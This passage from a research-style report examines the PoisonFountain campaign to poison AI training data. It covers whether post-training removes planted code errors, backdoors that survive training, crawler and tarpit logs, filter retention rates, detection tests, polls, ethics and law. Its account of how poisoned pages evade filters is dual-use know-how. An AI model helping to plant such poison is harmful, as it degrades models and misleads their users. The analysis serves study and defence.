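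The method corrects frequent errors better than rare ones. ByteDance's software first had the model attempt each problem 16 times. If a model makes a certain mistake 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance (0.95¹⁶) that none of the 16 attempts contains it, which leaves nothing to correct. ByteDance also dropped problems that the model already solved more than 87.5% of the time, because they taught it little. A planted error that spoiled one answer in 20 could therefore survive, though most users would not encounter it. An error involving an obscure library might appear in most answers about that library and still survive because no training task used the library.

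There is good evidence that a small amount of well-chosen training can change a model a great deal. Tu and colleagues took a model that had already trained on about 1.3 trillion tokens and gave it 10 billion more, less than 1% of the total. It averaged 25.2% on their tests when the added tokens came from ordinary Python files, and 46.4% when they came from a mixture of selected files and exercises written by a language model. This was additional pretraining, without rewards for passing tests, but it suggests that the last data a model trains on can have an effect far out of proportion to its share of the total. The experiment measured general ability, so it doesn't show whether such training removes particular errors.

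Backdoors survived post-training in Hu and colleagues' experiments because ordinary tests don't contain the trigger, so the tests never provoke the bad behaviour and training can't discourage it. If PoisonFountain's errors affected a model's everyday programming enough to trouble users, they would also tend to make it fail tests, and training could then correct them.

This protection applies only to things a computer can check. If a model learned from the campaign's prose pages to recommend a nonexistent version of Python in conversation, programming tests would not correct it.

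## What has been observed in crawlers and released models

Filters and post-training matter only if crawlers collect the poisoned pages. AI companies don't publish what their crawlers fetch, but website owners can see crawler visits in their server logs, and companies that handle traffic for many sites publish totals.

Akamai, which delivers web pages for large businesses, reported that AI bot traffic across its customers grew by 185 million requests a day in December 2025. Only some AI bots collect training data. Cloudflare reported in *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) that training accounted for 52% of crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. But TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access, found that training crawls fell by about 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while visits by retrieval bots rose by about 33%, according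 to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*. Cloudflare and TollBit see different websites and measured different periods, so both could be right.

Only crawls that collect training data can affect a model, and they are hard to separate from other crawls. Cloudflare classifies over 36% of crawler activity as mixed, meaning the same crawler serves several purposes. A website owner can't tell from a visit by one of these crawlers whether the page will end up in training data.

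### Whether crawlers obey robots.txt

By default, *Discourse Poison Fountain* feeds only crawlers that ignore robots.txt. Estimates of how often crawlers ignore the file vary widely. TollBit (2025) reported that 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, since its customers are publishers who want to control bots. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one study that found moderate compliance among AI bots and another in which the major AI crawlers generally respected the file. Earlier research summarised in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) found that crawlers comply less as the rules get stricter and that AI search crawlers rarely check the file.

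Part of the disagreement is about which programs the rules cover. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply when its ChatGPT-User program visits a page, because a person's question prompted the visit. Perplexity takes the same view of its equivalent program, while Anthropic says all three of its bots obey the file. These visits are for retrieval, so ChatGPT-User opening a forbidden page doesn't show whether GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, would do the same. TollBit's 13.26% figure doesn't show this either, because it covers all AI bots.

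Many crawlers also hide who they are. *Is Misinformation More Open?* cites research that attributes some apparent violations to impostors using another company's name. Schubert (2025) analysed a website's logs and found what looked like a crawler running on millions of internet addresses, many of which made only one request. The most common label, with 467,000 requests, was that of an ordinary browser on Windows. The visitors were recognisable as crawlers because they never downloaded the images or style files that a real browser needs.

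Krebs on Security (2025) reported that criminals supplied some of these disguises by infecting at least 700,000 household devices with software called Aisuru and renting out their internet connections. Experts said that a glut of such connections was fuelling data collection for AI projects. A site owner who sees a visitor on one of these connections download a poisoned page can't know which company receives it, or whether that company trains models.

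### Crawlers inside tarpits

Tarpit operators have good evidence that crawlers follow links to machine-made pages. In March 2026, pengfold (2026) reported that the tarpit Spigot was receiving 300,000 to 500,000 requests an hour. To reduce the traffic, pengfold began temporarily blocking any group of 512 neighbouring addresses if more than 5% of them sent requests within an hour. The blocklist soon held nearly 10,000 groups, about 0.12% of all IPv4 addresses.

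In *Pleased to share a page and explainer for the AI tarpit project*, the artist JulianOliver reported that a tarpit called Science is Poetry had just over half a million page reads a day in April. In one published log entry, a visitor that identified itself as Amazonbot, Amazon's crawler, downloaded an image several levels inside the tarpit.

*Webmaster! It's time to serve slop to AI crawlers* (iczelia, 2026) describes a smaller experiment, which used a tiny language model to write nonsense pages that link to more nonsense pages. The log from 27 May contains 18 requests for these pages in 26 seconds. It records the same internal address for every visitor, so it doesn't show whether one crawler or several made the requests.

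Website operators disagree about how crawlers react to being turned away. Akamai says that bots move on when they can't get the content they're looking for. Another operator, replying to monsieuricon on a social network for Linux developers, reported that known bots came back in disguise after the site limited their requests or gave them a fixed page. The bots seemed to accept an endless maze of easily generated nonsense, which took four to five million requests a day off the real server. Refusals are common. According to SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026), which uses Cloudflare's data, websites answered 23.8% of crawler requests in September 2026 with a code that means access is forbidden.

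These logs come from tarpits, which give a crawler new links on every page. Nobody appears to have published logs showing how often crawlers follow hidden links from ordinary websites to PoisonFountain's pages.

### What Common Crawl stored

A crawler's visit to a page doesn't show that anyone used the page for training. The company may have discarded the page, filtered it out or never trained a model on that crawl. Common Crawl is the best place to check whether a crawler kept a page it visited, because anyone can look up what Common Crawl has stored.

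Zhang and colleagues found eight public addresses that Reddit users had named as serving tarpit pages or poison, and looked them up in the six Common Crawl releases from January to June 2026. They counted a page only after downloading the stored copy and checking its contents:

| Address | Times captured | Different documents |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonFountain's own server | 14 | 14 |
| A tarpit called Nepenthes | 511 | 495 |
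| A blogger's home-made tarpit | 179 | 55 |
| Five other addresses | 0 | 0 |

Common Crawl's monthly releases in 2025 each held between two and three billion pages. If the early 2026 releases were similar in size, about one page in a billion came from PoisonFountain. The difference from Nepenthes may be because PoisonFountain sends its pages as plain text, with no links for a crawler to follow, while every Nepenthes page links to others.

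One of the five addresses with no captures was an independent website relaying PoisonFountain's pages. All 14 documents therefore came directly from the campaign's own server, which a developer can exclude with a single rule. Relaying is supposed to get around such blocks, but Zhang and colleagues found no sign that it had worked on Common Crawl. They could check only one relaying site, and others may never have been mentioned on Reddit. AI companies' own crawlers may also have collected many more pages than Common Crawl.

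Zhang and colleagues then rebuilt the published cleaning processes behind several well-known datasets and ran the 2,000 pages they had collected in August through them. For the campaign's prose, the results depended heavily on the process:

| Process | PoisonFountain prose kept | Genuine technical documentation kept |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 13.0% | 0.3% |
| C4 | 50.8% | 55.3% |
| DCLM-baseline | 0.1% | 0.2% |

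A single rule, which requires most words on a page to contain a letter, accounted for 97% of the removals of the campaign's prose, so the false statements had little to do with these results. The rule removed genuine documentation even more often because technical writing is full of numbers and symbols.

Of the 14 pages in Common Crawl, ten were code and four were prose. At the rates above, FineWeb's process would keep an average of about 0.5 of the four prose pages, and C4's would keep 2.

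Zhang and colleagues filtered the code with the process developed for StarCoder2's training data. It kept 93.6% of PoisonFountain's programs, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered files from GitHub. Of the programs the researchers had checked by hand, 66.5% were defective before filtering and 65.2% afterwards, so the process hardly distinguished good code from bad. All ten programs from Common Crawl passed too. However, StarCoder2's developers applied this process to files from code repositories, so the result mainly shows what could happen if someone uploaded the programs to GitHub.

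The only confirmed case of a trap page reaching a released training dataset involves a page from Nepenthes. Zhang and colleagues searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents that came from two 2025 crawls. Common Crawl had stored 36 Nepenthes pages in those crawls, and one of them was in FineWeb. That is close to the rate for the researchers' own version of the FineWeb process, which keeps 3.0% of such pages. The FineWeb release they searched ends with a crawl from June 2025, so it can't contain anything from PoisonFountain.

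### How much a terabyte a day would be

The page that Gergely Nagy requested from the campaign in January 2026 was 959 bytes long in compressed form. At that size, the campaign's target of one terabyte a day means

10¹² / 959 ≈ 1.04 billion responses a day,

or about 12,000 every second. That is more than five times the increase in daily AI bot requests that Akamai reported across all its customers.

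The traffic at real websites gives an idea of how many participants the campaign would need. This table assumes that each site answers every crawler request with a 959-byte page:

| Site | Crawler requests a day | Poison served a day | Similar sites needed for a terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagy's sites | 50 million | 48 GB | 21 |
| Spigot | 7–12 million | 7–12 GB | 87–145 |
| Science is Poetry | 0.5 million | 0.5 GB | about 2,100 |

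Reaching the target would take fewer responses if the pages were longer. Austin Weeks estimates that Miasma's pages are 2.5 kilobytes each, and at that size a terabyte would take 400 million responses. The campaign could lower the number further by measuring pages before compression, which often shrinks code to a third of its size or less. Even then, the dozen or so deployments that Zhang and colleagues found mentioned on Reddit would need very heavy traffic.

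Someone also has to pay for the bandwidth. pengfold's hosting company sent a warning when Spigot's server was on track for two terabytes in a month. A terabyte a day is 15 times as much, though many sites could share the cost.

A billion responses a day would match the number of pages in a monthly Common Crawl release in two or three days. Matching the release's volume would take more than a year, because it contains roughly 400 terabytes of uncompressed web pages, most of it markup. These figures compare what the campaign would serve with what Common Crawl keeps, and Common Crawl stored 14 of the campaign's pages in the first half of 2026. If those pages were as long as Nagy's, they would total about 13 kilobytes.

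The campaign does not appear to have published how much data it now serves, so outsiders can't tell how close it is to its target. Its server logs would show the amount, at least for pages that relaying sites don't cache.

### False answers from web searches

In 2026, DuckDuckGo falsely told users that President Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. This was the year's most widely reported success of AI poisoning, but it was unrelated to PoisonFountain. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported that posts with the same date and cause of death had appeared on Reddit. One said that Vice President Vance had infected the president and had since died, aged 205.

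The language models DuckDuckGo was using, which Dellinger listed, were too old to have learned about the June 2026 posts during training, although AdNews wrote that DuckDuckGo's model had absorbed the story. Mistral released Mistral Small 3 in January 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b that August, and Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October. The version of GPT-5.4 mini that Zhang and colleagues used in their study was dated 17 March 2026. The likely explanation is that DuckDuckGo's search found the posts and its software gave them to a model, which summarised them as news.

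The false answer later disappeared, according to AdNews, as one would expect of an error that came from retrieval.

The posts came from r/poisonai, which doesn't need PoisonFountain's server. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its posts are clearly satire. The system that wrote DuckDuckGo's answer evidently did not reject the story for describing a 205-year-old vice president, which a person would probably notice is impossible.

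A journalist's experiment earlier in the year worked the same way. Schneier (2026), in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes the journalist's account of spending 20 minutes on an article about a nonexistent hot-dog-eating championship and publishing it on a personal website. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI products were repeating the claim that the journalist was a champion, but Claude was not. A day is far too short for a company to collect a page, train a model on it and release the result, so the experiment did not show poisoning of training data, despite Schneier's title.

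In both cases, a little false material was enough to mislead a system that searches the web. Hardly anyone else had written about journalists' skill at eating hot dogs, so there was little for the search to find except the invented article. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that people don't need to publish much on a topic to influence what an AI system presents about it. Ford compared this to how brands already try to get their products into AI answers.

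Anyone who suspects that PoisonFountain has damaged a model can start by switching off web search and repeating the question that produced the error. If the error disappears, it probably came from a page the system had just read. If it remains, it may have come from training, but it could also be an ordinary mistake.

### Programming results in 2026

New models kept getting better at programming throughout 2026, which suggests that the campaign did not do severe, general damage. In atomic128's thread, the user msp26 argued in January that models were not getting worse, citing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as much better at writing code. msp26 was responding to the theory of "model collapse", which predicts that models will deteriorate as they train on other models' output. The campaign had only just become public, so the comment is not evidence of its effects.

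Rising scores are evidence against damage large enough to cancel out all other improvements, but they can't rule out a smaller loss. Suppose an old model solves 70% of a set of problems and its successor solves 80%, but would have solved 82% without the poisoned pages. The public would see a ten-point gain. Only the developer could discover the two-point loss, by training the same model again without those pages.

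Even with that second model, a small loss would be hard to measure. If a model solves a share s of n problems, the standard error of its score (the typical error due to chance) is roughly

√(s(1 − s) / n).

On a test of 500 problems, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.5. Two models would have to differ by about five points before chance became an unlikely explanation. By the same calculation, a developer would need at least 12,000 problems to detect a one-point loss reliably, though giving both models the same problems would reduce that number somewhat.

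The scores are even weaker evidence because some models released in 2026 may not have been trained on any of the campaign's pages. Zhang and colleagues date the release of the campaign's service to December 2025, and some developers were still training on older data in mid-2026. Neither improved scores nor new bugs in such models would be evidence of whether the poison works.

### What a trace of poisoning would look like

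The most obvious trace would be a model's answer that contains one of the campaign's inventions, such as the "Fort Worth Astros" or the misspelt Rust name JSONRPCErrorError. Researchers sometimes plant unique strings, called canary tokens, in a page to tell who has copied it. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) applies this idea to the programs that collect web pages for AI companies.

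PoisonFountain's errors make poor canaries because each seems to occur only once, and a model is unlikely to memorise something it meets once among trillions of tokens. If the campaign planted the same invented name in thousands of pages, outsiders could look for it, but developers could also search their data for the name and delete every page containing it.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that searching public indexes of web pages and code for the errors wouldn't work, because the errors don't recur. They also tested software that compares the names in a program with a list of names known to exist. It wrongly flagged 61.5% of genuine names as invented because they were missing from the list.

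A statistical test would have a better chance. A researcher would need a large set of poisoned pages along with the correct version of each altered line. For every error, the researcher could calculate

d = log p(wrong line | preceding text) − log p(correct line | preceding text),

where p is the probability the model assigns. A higher d means a stronger preference for the error. By itself, this would not show that the model had trained on the page, because some mistakes are naturally more plausible than others. The researcher would therefore compare pages that crawlers had taken with pages that the same software had generated but never put online. If d were clearly higher on average for the first group, training on the campaign's pages would be the most likely explanation.

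Al-Kaswan and others made a similar comparison for old Java bugs, but they could check which versions were in a public training collection. For PoisonFountain, outsiders have only the ten programs and four prose pages in Common Crawl, far too few for this comparison. The campaign's operators have an advantage because they could save each page they send to GPTBot or ClaudeBot and generate others that they never send out. They would still need access to a model's probabilities, which open-weight models allow but many commercial services limit or withhold.

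No published study appears to have carried out such a test on a released model.

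## How the campaign spread and the arguments over it

Most of PoisonFountain's first readers found it through the press. On 11 January 2026, The Register published an article about the campaign, and atomic128 posted it to Hacker News the same day. A moderator then replaced the link with one to the campaign's own page, so later readers were sent directly to the founders' statement. After five hours the thread had 147 points, which is roughly the number of users who had upvoted it.

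The campaign drew a second wave of attention in April, when web developer Stephanie published a blog post, "AI Resistance is Growing". She saw r/PoisonFountain as a hopeful sign that people "loathe" AI and are fighting it. speckx linked to the post on Hacker News on 20 April, where Sharma, in *Growing AI Resistance on Hacker News*, counted 300 points and 297 comments. Two days after the link went up, Gigazine covered the story in Japanese.

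About ten of the April commenters tried to mislead any model that might later train on the thread by agreeing that the video game Fortnite does not exist. The user suzzer99 recalled that Hacker News users had tried something similar a few years earlier with an invented game, and another commenter found its name, Qwitzatteracht. When suzzer99 asked ChatGPT about it, the chatbot treated the name as a misspelling of a term from the novel *Dune*. This suggests that the earlier attempt failed, though one question to one chatbot is weak evidence.

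By August, journalists were writing about AI poisoning more generally. AdNews reported on a Reddit community with 46,000 followers, but that community was r/poisonai, the group behind the rabies story, not r/PoisonFountain.

### Why people want to poison AI

The founders fear machine intelligence itself, but many website owners who like the idea of poisoning have more everyday complaints. iczelia wrote that bots from Meta and Anthropic had spent the week repeatedly requesting the same pages, and that most bots ignore robots.txt. In *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well*, Eric W. Bailey described feeling numb on learning that OpenAI had taken Bailey's writing without permission.

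Poisoned pages may not hurt whoever is sending the excess traffic. *Webspace Invaders*, an essay about running a small personal site, cites Cloudflare's figures for 26 April 2025. Identified AI bots made 4.1% of web requests that day, Google's main crawler made 11%, and other bots made about half, though some of those may have been AI crawlers in disguise. In speckx's thread, Legend2440 doubted that a crawler collecting training data would download the same page hundreds of times a day, since it needs only one copy, and suspected AI assistants that look up pages to answer questions. If so, poisoning training data would not reduce a site's hosting bill.

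Other people want AI companies to pay for data. In atomic128's thread, samrus compared the poison to copy protection, in which companies that pay get the real data and companies that steal it get the fake. fathermarz replied that the campaign's page doesn't read like that, because it just calls AI a threat and describes how to push back. The two aims would conflict if a company offered to pay, because an owner who wanted money would hand over clean data, while the founders would still want the model damaged.

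Some people who resent the crawlers don't want to fight them. brennan.day's *Apathetic, Intentionally* expresses sympathy for people who block AI bots but explains the decision to leave the site open, partly because bots can ignore robots.txt.

Commenters in April disagreed about which motive is typical. slg thought most opponents of AI worry about things like an employer replacing them with software that does the job worse, and don't fear superintelligence, since that would mean believing the industry's claims about its own products. concinds called this a power struggle over who gets to define the movement, and pointed out that some people have rational arguments against AI based on the risk of extinction.

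Reporting on data centres supports slg, at least for the wider backlash. Fortune (2026) counted at least 142 activist groups in 24 US states organising against data-centre construction, and found that ordinary local concerns motivated them more than existential risk did. The Week mentions water use and utility bills. Only a minority of AI's opponents therefore seem to share the founders' reason for opposing it, which may explain why much of the campaign's support comes from people with other aims.

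### Whether people "loathe" AI

The user tptacek thought that Stephanie had mistaken the views of a concentrated group of enthusiasts for the general mood, and predicted that some people would always loathe AI, as some loathe smartphones and television. Opinion polls show that unease about AI is much more common than this comparison suggests, although "loathe" is too strong a word for it.

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults from 22 to 28 June, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. The question was whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* compares the answers with those from earlier years:

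| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all the growth in concern came between 2022 and 2023. Since then the share of people who are concerned has stayed between 50% and 52%, and differences that small could easily be due to chance. If resistance to AI grew in 2026, it was probably because people who were already worried became more active.

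NBC News (2026) polled 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. Feelings towards AI were negative for 46% of them, positive for 26% and neutral for 27%, according to Gizmodo's *People Hate AI Even More Than They Hate ICE, Poll Finds*. AI's net score (positive minus negative) was therefore −20. Fortune reported that only the Democratic Party, at −22, and Iran, at −53, scored lower among the subjects in the poll. Political Wire's *Most Voters Are Wary of AI* (2026) reported that 57% of respondents thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits, while 34% thought the opposite.

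People can view AI negatively without loathing it or refusing to use it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a February survey of 5,119 adults, found that about half of Americans use AI chatbots and roughly a quarter do so every day, though it also describes them as "deeply skeptical" of AI. In remarks from August included in Simon Willison's collection of posts on the AI backlash, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the public has a negative view of AI and called this a crisis of trust.

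None of these polls asked whether people approve of sabotaging AI. Tens of millions of Americans are worried about the technology, while Zhang and colleagues found only about a dozen people on Reddit who claimed to have put PoisonFountain on a website.

### Self-defence and deterrence

Supporters often describe poisoning as self-defence against theft. In speckx's thread, jimmaswell rejected the word "stealing", arguing that if a person may learn from a book, so may a machine. ToucanLoucan answered that a human brain isn't a product sold by subscription, and can't study every Rembrandt and produce more in five minutes. ToucanLoucan also saw nothing dishonest in poisoning, arguing that it would be duplicitous for artists to supply tainted pictures to a company that had asked for them, but that a company that helps itself to whatever is online should check what it takes.

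This argument defends an artist who alters their own pictures better than it defends a website that relays PoisonFountain's pages. The artist's changes are meant to make the copied work less useful to whoever copies it. A gardening site that adds a hidden link to the orbit program leaves its own articles as useful to a crawler as before. Those articles are protected only if the company notices the poison and discards the whole site. PoisonFountain's pages also go to every crawler that follows the link, including Common Crawl's, whose data researchers use too.

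The founders claim self-defence on a much larger scale, since they believe the human species is at stake. If they are right, some faulty code is a very small harm by comparison. But people who justify harm as self-defence normally also have to show that it is likely to help and that no less harmful method would do. The project insider ruled out milder methods because AI has already spread worldwide, but poisoned pages can't undo that spread either.

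Poison might also work as a deterrent. jordanb compared it to a "Beware of Dog" sign, in that companies worried about poison might start to obey robots.txt. For this to work, ignoring the file has to cost a company more than it gains. Suppose that a share π of the pages behind robots.txt are poisoned, that each good page is worth b to the company, and that each poisoned page does damage c after filtering. The company loses by taking the pages only if

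πc > (1 − π)b.

If one forbidden page in 1,000 is poisoned, each poisoned page has to do more than 999 times as much harm as a good page does good to outweigh the good pages. Only a handful of sites are taking part, so the true share is probably far lower. A company could also block the poisoned sites and keep scraping other sites that forbid it.

dspillett raised more practical doubts. Most scrapers don't share lists of good and bad sites, so driving one away does not discourage the next. A site that serves enough poison to have a noticeable effect has already paid for the traffic. And the sign may attract the dog's intended victims, since a warning to stay out can mark the original writing that scrapers most want.

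### Whether it is civil disobedience

*In the face of rampant AI* (2026), an article by three Monash University researchers published by Stuff and originally by The Conversation, makes the fullest moral case for data poisoning. The researchers place it in a tradition that includes Rosa Parks refusing to give up her bus seat, hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls, and farm workers breaking machinery. They argue that poisoning may be ethical civil disobedience if AI companies operate with state approval in ways that damage people's rights to privacy, copyright or secure work. They quote the philosopher John Rawls, who called civil disobedience a stabilising device of a constitutional system, even though it is illegal by definition.

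PoisonFountain only partly fits John Rawls's definition of civil disobedience. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls defined it as a public, nonviolent and conscientious political act, contrary to law, that usually aims to change laws or government policies. People who commit it show respect for the law in general by acting openly and accepting the legal consequences. PoisonFountain is nonviolent, and its founders give a political reason for it. But they are anonymous, the links are hidden, and the pages are designed to pass for honest work, whereas Rosa Parks's protest worked partly because everyone could see who was breaking which rule and why. The founders also aren't asking a government to change anything, since they have given up on regulation.

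Some philosophers think this definition is too narrow. In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), Candice Delmas defends some "uncivil" disobedience, which can be covert or anonymous, when people face serious injustice. Salting the sugar bowls would count as uncivil disobedience, and so would PoisonFountain. Defending the campaign on these grounds means arguing that the injustice is serious and the sabotage proportionate, without appealing to the moral authority of people who protested openly and went to jail for it.

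The Monash researchers are also too confident about the method, repeating the 250-document figure without mentioning the hidden trigger. In *AI poisoning*, a Polish essay responding to their article, Wilkowski (2026) doubts that such attacks amount to resistance at all. Wilkowski argues that the creative industries are under threat because AI tools keep getting better, and that an attack affecting one user or one system doesn't change that. An effective attack would have to be universal and make AI useless for at least some of its most critical purposes.

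### Harm to people who use AI

An attack that met Wilkowski's standard would hurt many bystanders. The Monash researchers concede that people trust AI systems too much, so a damaged model could add to the harms the poisoners want to prevent. In atomic128's thread, akkad33 asked what would happen if someone relied on a poisoned model for medical advice and died. nxpnsv answered that relying on a model for that is already unsafe, and awkward pointed out that several people have to make bad decisions before faulty training data can lead to a death.

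Those replies spread the blame without removing the poisoner's share. A company that sells an unreliable medical assistant is responsible for selling it, but someone who deliberately made the assistant worse has also contributed to the result. Neither the patient nor the owner of a satellite whose engineer trusted a program with the wrong radius for the Earth has agreed to this.

HotGarbage welcomed the prospect of worse models, writing that a loss of trust in their output "cannot come soon enough". Distrust could protect people, but they will learn it only from errors they notice. Silent errors, which harm users most, would therefore do little to bring about the loss of trust that HotGarbage wants.

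TechRadar's main concern is the specialised systems that hospitals, banks and government agencies use, because these often rely on narrower datasets and have fewer security checks. PoisonFountain's pages are unlikely to get into a hospital's own records, but they could still affect such a system if its makers built it on a general model trained on web data.

fathermarz objected that developers will carry on regardless, so poisoners will only make their models unstable and unsafe. This should trouble the founders more than it troubles a site owner with a large hosting bill. A model that is worse at everything might be less dangerous. A model that is nearly as capable but less predictable could be more so. The experiments on emergent misalignment are a poor match for a web crawl, but they are a reason to doubt that damaging a model always makes it safer.

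Some critics call the campaign useless and others call it dangerous, but they can't both be entirely right. If the pages have no effect on models, the campaign harms no users and only uses some bandwidth and effort. If the effect is large, so is the harm to users. The worst case for the founders is in between, where models make errors on obscure subjects that hurt the few people who rely on those answers but don't slow anyone down.

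### Who gains and whether development slows

ersiees asked in January whether it was too late for poisoning, and whether it would cement the position of the companies that already dominate AI. In April, ferguess_k described how this could happen. If poisoning worked even partly, companies would train on reliable material that they had collected before it became widespread. A newcomer without such a collection would have to use the dirtier web.

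Newcomers can still download large public collections that predate the campaign, but these don't cover new software, and cleaning newer data costs money. Scoring a collection of 20 trillion tokens would cost an estimated $45 million, which a leading company could easily pay but a university or a small firm could not. krautburglar argued that Google also has an advantage, because commercial publishers might poison OpenAI or Anthropic but need visitors from Google's search engine too much to shut Google out.

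randomcatuser predicted that researchers would have to invent ways to remove poisoned data, which could lead to lasting advances in data filtering. __bb was reminded of Neal Stephenson's novel *Anathem*, in which businesses fill a future internet with bad information so that people have to buy their filters.

Supporters have two main answers to the charge that poisoning won't stop AI. bmacho hoped it would buy time, though the value of a delay depends on its length and on what people do with it. elictronic thought developers would give up once they could no longer easily make money from their models, but added that investors' money currently makes this a negligible worry. The poison would matter financially only if it made models so much worse or more expensive that customers or investors left.

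Open local opposition to data centres has had more visible results than data poisoning, and residents can find out whether they succeeded. According to a report cited by Fortune from Data Center Watch, a project that tracks these disputes, opponents blocked at least $18 billion worth of data-centre projects and delayed another $46 billion over two years. Some of those projects may move elsewhere, so the totals may overstate the effect on AI as a whole.

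### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Shortly before the April discussion, the backlash against AI turned violent. According to a criminal complaint described in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, a 20-year-old man threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then drove to the company's headquarters and threatened to kill everyone inside. The Week reported that prosecutors had charged him with attempted murder. A few days before the attack, someone had fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data-centre project.

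The attack has no reported link to PoisonFountain. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reported that the suspect had posted 34 messages on the chat server of Pause AI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. The group said none of the messages contained an explicit call for violence.

Stephanie responded to the attack by calling for resistance to remain peaceful. Poisoning is peaceful in the sense that it targets software, and in January Futurism had introduced PoisonFountain as an option for readers who found calls to blow up data centres too extreme. The founders ask people to publish bad code, though their talk of weapons and a "war effort" is in tension with Stephanie's appeal.

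### The law

The Monash researchers say the legal position of individual poisoners is unclear, and that criminal penalties may apply under American or British computer-misuse laws. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to take appropriate measures to prevent and detect data poisoning.

The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to knowingly transmit a program, information, code or command and by doing so intentionally cause unauthorised damage to a protected computer. Nearly any computer connected to the internet is protected, and "damage" includes impairing the integrity of data or a program.

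A poisoned page is information, and the founders' stated wish to "inflict damage" would help a prosecutor prove intent. Intent would be harder to prove against a site owner who only wanted to keep crawlers away. The defence would probably argue that the AI company's own crawler requested the page and that the company chose to train a model on it. The prosecution would also struggle to prove that a particular page had damaged a particular model. But the Act also covers attempts and conspiracies, so the campaign could be unlawful even if it did no damage.

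Companies can sue under the same Act, but usually only if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. Those losses can include the reasonable cost of assessing the damage and restoring data, so a developer might try to claim the cost of cleaning poisoned training data. Companies might also sue for breach of contract, since the Monash researchers think interfering with a model would probably violate AI companies' terms of service. However, those terms bind only people who have agreed to them, and a website owner may never have opened an account.

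Whether the crawler had permission to copy the site is largely a separate matter. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court held that collecting pages open to the public probably isn't unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The ruling protects crawlers from one kind of claim but doesn't require website owners to publish accurate pages.

Copyright is less settled. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that AI companies' training on books was fair use on the facts before them. One also held that fair use did not cover Anthropic's library of pirated copies, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Even if a company has infringed a copyright, the owner would normally have to seek a remedy in court and could not count on the infringement as a defence for sabotage.

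British law may be riskier for poisoners. Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorised acts committed with intent to impair a program or the reliability of data, or with recklessness about doing so. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. Recklessness matters because a site owner might relay the pages knowing what they are for, without sharing the founders' aim.

An act is unauthorised under that law if the person responsible for the computer hasn't consented to it. A company that sends out a crawler plainly consents to receiving web pages, but English case law limits that kind of implied consent. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a dismissed employee had sent a former employer about five million emails. The High Court held that the owner of a mail server consents to receiving ordinary email, but not email sent to disrupt the system.

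A prosecutor could argue by analogy that a crawler's operator hasn't consented to receiving pages designed to spoil its data. The important difference is that the employee sent the emails, whereas a crawler fetches the pages itself. An owner who had disallowed those pages in robots.txt, as the Discourse plugin does by default, could add that the operator had notice to stay away.
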